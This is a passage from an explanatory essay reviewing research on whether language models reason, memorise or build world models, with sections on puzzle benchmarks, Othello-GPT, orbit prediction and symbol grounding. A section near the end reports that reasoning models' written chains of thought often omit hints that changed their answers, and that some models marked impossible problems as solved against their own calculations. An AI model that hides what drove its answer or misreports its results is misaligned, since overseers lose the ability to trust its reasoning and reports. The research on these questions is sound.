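If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 60, the trained model has memorised 40 bits about that passage.

To find the most a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style transformers on random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. As the training sets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

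By this measure, a model with 8 billion weights can memorize about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention one such model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about one bit of capacity for every 500 tokens, so the model can have memorized only a small fraction of its training text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorized specific passages until they reached their capacity. With still larger training sets, the models stored less about individual passages and learned more patterns that applied to new text.

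Capacity depends on the model and the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier estimates at 2 to 4 bits per weight, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 in another family of small transformers trained on random labels. All these figures are far too low for Block's machine, but they don't rule out interpolation, because a model could handle many inputs by blending a limited stock of examples.

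### Changing a familiar task

If a model has learned a general method, changing details that don't affect the method shouldn't change its scores much. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 of the word problems in a popular school mathematics test into templates, so that they could swap the names and numbers without changing the solution method. The models' scores varied noticeably between versions of the same problems, and fell when only the numbers changed.

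In a further test, the researchers added irrelevant remarks to the problems. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%. School problems rarely contain numbers that the solution doesn't need, so the models may have learned to use every number they find. That habit works well on the original test, where a model can get the right answer without working out which numbers matter.

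These models date from 2024 or earlier. Millière and Buckner mention another well-known failure, from 2023, in which models gave wrong answers to variations on an old trick question, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. They conclude that good performance on a test is only provisional evidence of competence, the underlying ability. But poor performance can also mislead, if something unrelated to the ability interferes.

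People also reason worse about unfamiliar content. In the Wason selection task, they decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. They do better when the rule is about underage drinking than when it is about letters and numbers, although the logic is the same. Millière and Buckner cite a 2024 study by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues that found the same effect in language models. The models were also less confident on the problems that took people longer.

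These effects count against the idea that a model solves a problem purely by applying a formal rule, but they don't show that it can't reason, just as the human preference for believable syllogisms doesn't show that people can't. The size of the effect also matters, and GPT-4's gap between common and rare shift ciphers was very large.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In the best-known test of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) used puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules, and a program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's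 agent unless their own agent is there too.

The researchers tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

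Two results seemed especially damaging. Giving the models the solution algorithm to carry out didn't help. And Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that solutions to the larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. They concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

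Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the experiments were at fault. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet models lost points for failing to find one. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a puzzle with 12 or 13 disks would use up the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. Some models had stopped listing moves and wrote that the list was getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, the models usually wrote a correct one, although there were only a few trials.

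Lawsen is right about the impossible puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues now consider only cases with fewer than six pairs. But the models had already failed with three pairs. The token limit also doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the 255 moves take about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged their own limits. But according to Shojaee and colleagues, the typical failure at eight disks was a wrong move at around move 40. The programs show that the models could write out the algorithm, but the algorithm is a textbook example that they had probably seen many times.

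Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long outputs, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. In a four-person boat, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but they repeat the same two trips, so the solution's length is a poor measure of its difficulty.

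What does a sudden collapse show? Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, expected genuine algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually, and heuristic pattern matching to fail abruptly. They found abrupt failures in nine puzzles, using models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. But suppose a model knows the right method for the Tower of Hanoi and makes each move correctly 99% of the time. It would then solve the puzzle this often:

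| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

We should therefore expect an abrupt drop even from a system that follows the right rule but occasionally slips. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, which otherwise treats Apple's results as devastating, concedes that many people also fail with eight disks. The puzzles still show that these models were unreliable over long calculations, which matters in practice whatever the cause.

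Better organization can overcome this unreliability. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that divides the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single steps and uses repeated answers to catch mistakes. It solved the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The whole system achieved this, rather than a model working alone.

### Newer models and harder tests

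The accuracy of later models still collapses, but at a higher level of difficulty. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, logic puzzles at several levels of difficulty. On ten of these puzzles, GPT-5 solved 33 of 50 instances at the normal level but only 4 of 50 at the hard level. It also sometimes wrote less on hard instances. On a puzzle called Mosaic, its average output fell from about 21,900 tokens to 8,900.

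*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) is the most informative successor to Apple's experiment. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. The paper uses randomly generated formulas that turn a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. Each formula has many small terms and outputs 1 if an odd number of them equal 1. The model is given the first terms of a formula and 32 examples of inputs and outputs, and has to identify the next term from 220 possibilities.

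To do this, the model must first work out what the known terms contribute to each example and cancel those contributions. There are 127 known terms, and about half are switched on in any example, so the model must evaluate about 2,000 terms across the examples. Koplow and colleagues designed the test to require both the known terms and the examples. Because the formulas are random, the models are very unlikely to have seen them before.

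They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both from 2026, with and without the ability to write and run code:

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code were server errors. The models could evidently write a procedure that works for formulas of all these lengths, but couldn't carry it out reliably token by token. In another experiment, with two smaller Qwen models, Koplow and colleagues let a model solve one step with code and then switched off its ability to run code. The successful program was still in the context, but accuracy on the next step fell to about chance.

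Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because the programs for their puzzles are so well known that a model could reproduce them from memory. They compare this to a student using software in a mathematics exam. But they accept that tools are valuable when the model has to work out an unknown program, and the random formulas come much closer to that case. The table is therefore good evidence that models have more than content-specific associations, and equally good evidence that they can't always apply a general rule unaided.

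ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, instead puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to discover the rules by playing. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Opus worked out on the first level that objects move in mirror image. On the second level it discovered that it could move the axis of reflection, but then made up rules about punching holes. Progress has been quick, however. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) cites a report that Claude Opus 5, released in July, set a new record.

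The impossible boat puzzles also have a successor, which tests whether models notice the impossibility. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, October 2026) gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In some, the load was more than the beam could bear, so one of the requested quantities had no valid value. Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 such beams, although it calculated the collapse load precisely when asked for that alone. When Opus 5 was asked only whether the load was possible, on a new set of problems, it rejected every impossible design and accepted every possible one.

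If Opus 5 had been tested only on full answers, it would have seemed unable to recognize an impossible beam. The next model, Opus 5.5, rejected all 70 impossible designs in the original sets, even when the excess was only 0.01%, and none of the 70 possible ones. GPT-6.1-Sol did the same.

### Meaning from nonsense words

All these tests are designed to find where pattern matching fails. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) instead ask how much it can do. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a text with invented ones, but kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "for", and endings such as "-ed". They then asked models to translate the result into ordinary English.

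A model given enough of the surrounding nonsense text translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". The original sentence, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair". Gemini 2.5 Pro turned a passage about "strith phlaint" and "sprarb phlaint" back into an explanation of how federal law overrides state law, but it gave the wrong example, warnings on cigarette packets instead of information on medical devices.

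Gemini 3 Pro recovered the same passage even when the word "BLANK" replaced every content word. It also supplied the name "Massachusetts", which nobody could infer from blanks, so some memory of the passage, or of similar court cases, probably helped.

Memorisation can't explain the results for texts newer than the models. In a sports report published on the day of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "88 receptions for 884 yards" and correctly recognised an offer of a one-year deal for $12 million. But it turned seven years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth", which is nearly the opposite.

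Another text was an online post asking whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw. The OpenAI model o3 first took it to be about the seasoning MSG. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef from the sandwich-meat shelf. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas discuss only a few examples in detail, so it is unclear how often such translations go wrong.

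These results fit interpolation well but are hard to explain as recitation. Gemini was trained on a great deal of writing about football, and the numbers and sentence structure narrowed down what the report could mean. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think people understand language in much the same way, and that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence rather than an alternative to it. They point out that adults who can define an even number still sometimes mistake 798 for an odd one. They also think people reason rigorously largely with the help of notation, diagrams and language, which would make a model that needs code for a long calculation similar to a person who needs paper for one.

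### New mathematics as a test

A common version of the pattern-matching claim is that models only recombine what is in their training data. In a weak sense this is true of any mathematician, since new proofs use known definitions and techniques. The claim becomes interesting if it means that models can't find ideas that solve unsolved problems. The mathematics of 2026 is a direct test of that, because a model can't have memorized a proof that didn't exist.

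In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Computer scientists had spent decades looking for a method that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The AI was OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, and the researchers verified, simplified and clarified its work.

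A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the models found the proof on October 18, and that a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. A computer can check each step of that version, so the proof can't be text that merely sounds like mathematics.

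According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Koplow and colleagues cite this as a sign that models can reason somewhat beyond their training data. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence that AI found the approach by itself.

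At the other extreme, Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) describes an unreleased model that was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, so a large team of agents is not always necessary.

These results refute the strong claim that models can't go beyond known solutions. They don't show how the models found the ideas, and a long search through combinations of known techniques may have played a large part. Reinforcement learning probably helped too. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* notes that it lets models develop sequences of actions that never appeared in their pretraining data. Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because a program can check many of the answers, so success there doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, such as in an unfamiliar game.

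### Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

A model's chain of thought can show whether the model is using a general rule only if the written steps actually produce its answer. Otherwise, the text may apply the rule step by step while the model reaches its answer another way.

Millière and Buckner point out that a reasoning model's written steps need not build on one another as the lines of a person's proof do. They cite studies by Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct. Models sometimes did even better after training on chains of thought that were invalid or made no sense, so the extra text evidently helped for some reason other than its apparent meaning.

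A written explanation can also leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025.

Yang and Wang's beam and disk problems provide newer evidence, from the replies themselves rather than the chains of thought behind them. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full answers to 74 impossible problems in the main set and marked them as solved. In 27 of these replies, all from the two Opus models, the verdict contradicted the accompanying calculation, which gave a limit below the stated load or speed. The replies often said outright that the design exceeded this limit. For the beams, the contradiction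 may be partly because a single verdict covered four quantities, three of which still had valid values.

Written steps are still necessary for calculations too long for a model to complete in a single pass. In those cases the model's answer depends on the text, but the text may omit a hint, contain irrelevant steps or carry information in a form that a reader would misinterpret. Researchers can test this dependence by changing a written step and checking whether the answer changes, much as they intervene on a model's internal vectors.

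## Do transformers build models of the world?

A transformer could go beyond pattern matching by learning an internal picture of what a text describes, including how it is laid out and how it changes. Researchers call such a picture a world model. They disagree about whether transformers have one, partly because they use the term in several senses.

Millière and Buckner define a world model, in the minimal sense, as an internal representation that mirrors the structure of some domain and that the system's success depends on. A subway map mirrors the order of the stations, and a passenger relying on it would get lost if two stations were swapped on the map. A stronger sense also requires the model to be globally coherent, so that two routes ending at the same station end at the same point on the map. Another strong sense requires that the system can use the model to simulate what hasn't happened,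 such as the effect of closing a station.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds conditions that exclude trivial cases. A simple function, such as a linear probe, must be able to read the world model from the network's internal state, but no equally simple function may be able to read it from the input or the output. If one could read it from the input, the network would have learned nothing, and if one could read it from the output, the task itself would have forced the network to represent it. Changing the representation must also change what the network does. A table listing the right tic-tac-toe board for every sequence of moves would not count as a model of the game, even though it would be perfectly accurate.

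### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Which moves are legal therefore depends on who owns each square, but a list of moves such as "C5, D6" doesn't show this directly, because a disc can change colour many times in a game.

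In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and it was not told that C4 is next to B4 or even that there is a board. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorized games can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the full range of games.

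They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's vectors. A small neural network used as a probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time at the best layer, against about 26% when applied to an untrained model. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because the model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, so the same direction in its vectors stands for black on one turn and white on the next. Linear probes work well when discs are labelled "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

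To find out whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues changed the model's vectors until the probe gave a different colour for one disc. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the model's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after it, counting both missing and illegal moves. The method worked just as well for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the right moves for such boards from its training games, so this is strong evidence that it computes them from its internal board.

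Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the minimal sense. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game and concluded that all of them had also learned the layout of the board.

### One rule or many?

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report on reverse-engineering the model, found many separate rules for flipping discs, each for a small part of the board. A programmer would write one rule and apply it everywhere. One rule in the model is roughly that if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now probably belong to that player. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 in fact belongs to the opponent, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. Individual feed-forward units also detect patterns of discs that make a particular move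 legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and units in three layers recognized about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model also had a single compact method, but their best guess was that it did not.

The transformer's design may explain much of this. Updating the board move by move can take 60 consecutive steps, but the model has only 8 layers. If it finishes working out the board after move 20 in layer 6, the lower layers can't use that result at move 21, because attention in each layer reads only the output of the layers below it. The model has to reconstruct the board from the moves each time, and applying many approximate rules in parallel is a reasonable way to do so. One commenter on the report adds that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks if it ran on parallel hardware.

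Millière and Buckner take the many rules as evidence that Othello-GPT lacks a globally coherent model. But the rules show how the network computes the board, and a collection of rules could still produce a consistent board. The remaining mistakes are better evidence of incoherence. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58, even though the model's first choice is almost always legal.

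### Getting around Manhattan

Checking whether a model's next step is legal can be a very weak test. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random would make a legal move in over 99% of positions.

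They proposed testing coherence more directly. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow the continuations that tell the two states apart. To apply this, they trained transformers on directions for journeys between Manhattan intersections, written as sequences of compass directions. Some models saw only shortest routes, some saw shortest routes for artificially varied street lengths, and some saw random wandering. In the table, 1 is a perfect score:

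| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Treats the same state alike | Tells different states apart | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, varied lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys, and a probe could identify the current intersection from the model's vectors 91% of the time. But the model was almost useless once detours took it off the usual routes.

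The researchers also drew the street map that each model's directions implied. Even for the model trained on random routes, the map contained streets pointing in impossible directions and passing over other streets. When the researchers added errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional slips don't explain the impossible streets. Yet when half of all turns were detours, the same model still coped 97% of the time, so a model can be incoherent by this standard and robust in practice.

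The coverage of the training data evidently matters a great deal. The same tests on Othello gave a similar result. Othello-GPT did well, and it kept producing nearly perfect games when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. A version trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert games, like drivers' shortest routes, cover only a small part of what the rules allow.

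### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which predicts their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to falling apples and tides. The gravitational force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

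where $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits makes the same step from Kepler to Newton.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a small new task, which was to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. This should be easy for a model that had been using something like Newton's law to predict positions.

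The predicted forces were poor. To see what law they implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a check, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. Its predictions led the symbolic regression to Newton's law in all five samples. The training examples were therefore sufficient for a system that already had the right quantities.

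The orbit of a light planet around a heavy sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, so the test might seem unfair. But the researchers included two true force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the model mostly had to work out only the effect of distance. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses, and again got a nonsensical law.

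Fine-tuning shows what a model readily builds on, which isn't necessarily everything it represents. In the same paper, transformers trained on Othello often treated different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This suggests a model trained to predict moves may retain only as much information about the board as it needs to predict them. But learning to predict moves also helped with new tasks. After fine-tuning to judge which colour had more discs, a transformer already trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

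### Changing what attention can see

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the orbit model's failure in how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and made each interval a token. The model starts with an unrelated random vector for each token, so it has to learn from the data that intervals 3,500 and 3,501, for example, are neighbours.

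The model had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from the trained model's token vectors, they got an $R^2$ of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, and a force that depends on distance is hard to calculate without accurate distances. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, they found that when they doubled the number of intervals, they needed about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

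They therefore gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. With this method, small errors accumulate when a model uses its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the input positions during training, so that the model learned to handle slightly wrong positions. With suitable noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of data they tested.

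The model still didn't learn Newton's law. With a context of 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from the model's vectors almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$), but they read the force less accurately ($R^2 \approx 0.9$). The model had apparently learned Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

Liu and colleagues then let attention see only the two most recent positions. Newton's laws explain why two are enough. If $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$ and $\Delta t$ is a short time between steps, then

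$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_i}{|\mathbf{r}_i|^3}$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term is the pull of gravity, which bends the path towards the sun. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so the easiest way to predict the next position is to compute the last term. Probes could now read the force almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.999$), while their accuracy for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

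Attention gives a transformer access to the whole history, so it can predict the next step without summarizing that history as a current state. Restricting attention removed this option and changed what the model learned, although the planets and the objective stayed the same. However, the models with long contexts predicted orbits more accurately. A window of two tokens would also be too short for language, where the word that determines what a pronoun refers to may be much further back.

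Other designs sometimes do better here. Vafa and colleagues tested models on a point that moves left and right along a line with five positions. They checked whether the models, after fine-tuning, treated different histories alike if those histories ended at the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM, which has to carry a state from step to step, scored 0.78. But on Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and the LSTM 0.56.

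The 2026 result doesn't fully answer the 2025 one. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so they haven't shown that their model would apply the force to a new task. Their data was also simpler, with one planet at a time and a sun of constant mass. They think a model that computes forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation. They did show that the earlier failure wasn't a fixed limit of transformers.

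### Maps inside language models

Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) tested whether models trained on ordinary text represent where places are and when events happened. They gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of almost 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the $R^2$ on places not used to train the probe was 0.91. Similar probes estimated when historical figures died (0.84) and when songs, films and books came out (0.89). Locations within New York City were much harder to predict (0.36), probably because most of the places were obscure.

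A probe could get such results even if the model had no map and represented only which country a place is in. The probe could learn each country's coordinates and place every city at its country's centre. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe with one country left out at a time. With no country left out, the probe put about 7% of the other places closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself. For places in the omitted country, the figure rose to 16%, still far better than the 50% expected by chance. The probe tended to put the omitted country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence for a real map, since the model could still be combining larger regions.

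Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also point out that simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough information about geography, since people mention Lyon more often with Paris than with Tokyo. More work would be needed to show that the network learned its map rather than taking it over from such counts. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data and found that a smaller Llama-2 model represents dates and places along curved shapes. This describes the structure in more detail but doesn't show that the model uses it.

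The evidence that language models use their internal maps is weaker than the evidence for Othello. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units that respond to place or time, and they report that basic interventions confirmed that these units matter. The experiment that swapped Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that this model uses some relations between places. Neither experiment moved a city on a model's internal map and checked whether the distances and directions in its answers changed to match. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their findings as basic ingredients of a world model.

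Tests of coherence have also found inconsistencies in language models. In a 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. It solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further statements could be true often differed, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones may score differently.

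### Simulating what hasn't happened

Millière and Buckner see no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves to find a good one. It would have had little reason to learn this, since its training games consisted of random moves.

Language models can simulate more explicitly, by writing down what would happen. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model predicts the result of each possible action and a search program decides which actions to explore further. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language models specifically to predict what a computer terminal, search engine or other tool will return after a given action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes this approach as using the world model as a separate simulator.

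Here "world model" describes the whole network by its purpose. The network might predict well without containing a coherent internal model, just as the street models gave good directions without a coherent map. But if its predictions remain accurate for actions unlike those in its training data, the network as a whole can do what the third sense requires, however it represents the knowledge internally.

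### From board games to language models

Small, closed domains are useful because researchers know the correct answer and can compare a model's internal board with the real one, or its forces with Newton's. A single success in such a domain can also refute a general claim. Othello-GPT learned to use an internal representation of the board from sequences of moves alone, which disproves the claim that training on sequences only ever teaches surface statistics.

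Success with Othello doesn't show that large language models also model the world at large. Othello has exact rules, every move list determines a single board, and 20 million random games cover the possibilities well. Text is more like the championship games, because it describes the world incompletely and often wrongly, and people write mostly about a narrow range of situations. The "bag of heuristics" report also warns that its model may be unusually large for its task, which leaves room for many special rules that a model with less spare capacity might have to replace with general ones.

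Failures in one model don't easily generalize to others either. The orbit model was trained only on coordinates, while a language model's training text includes Newton's law many times. Still, a model that can state the law may not apply it unprompted. In one test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions along its orbit and ten values of the force, and asked them to fill in the remaining force values. The models mostly did badly, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems.

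Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems is local world models that each work for a limited range of inputs. A language model could then have a usable model of a chessboard but only scattered facts about the streets of a city, so researchers would have to test for a world model in each domain separately.

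## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

A language model may internally represent Lyon as closer to Paris than to Tokyo, but this doesn't explain why its word "Lyon" would refer to a city in France, since a model trained on text has had no contact with anything else. Researchers are split on whether text is enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

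In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese can look up any string of characters, but will find only more characters and never the things they stand for. Harnad was thinking of programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He proposed connecting some of those symbols to what a system's senses detect.

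Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models face the same difficulty, even though they compute with vectors instead of symbols. Researchers also use "grounding" for linking a word to other words, to a database or to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that each of these links connects one representation to another and doesn't explain what connects any of them to the world. They think this is also true of Harnad's own solution.

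### The argument from form

The best-known argument that text is not enough comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU stands for natural language understanding). It can be set out like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. A system can't learn what is absent from its training data.
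4. Therefore, a language model can't learn meaning.

Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs,

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ contains expressions and $I$ contains communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Listeners do this partly through the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next, and partly through their knowledge of the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller argue that form alone provides too little information to learn either the conventional meanings or the intents.

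In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

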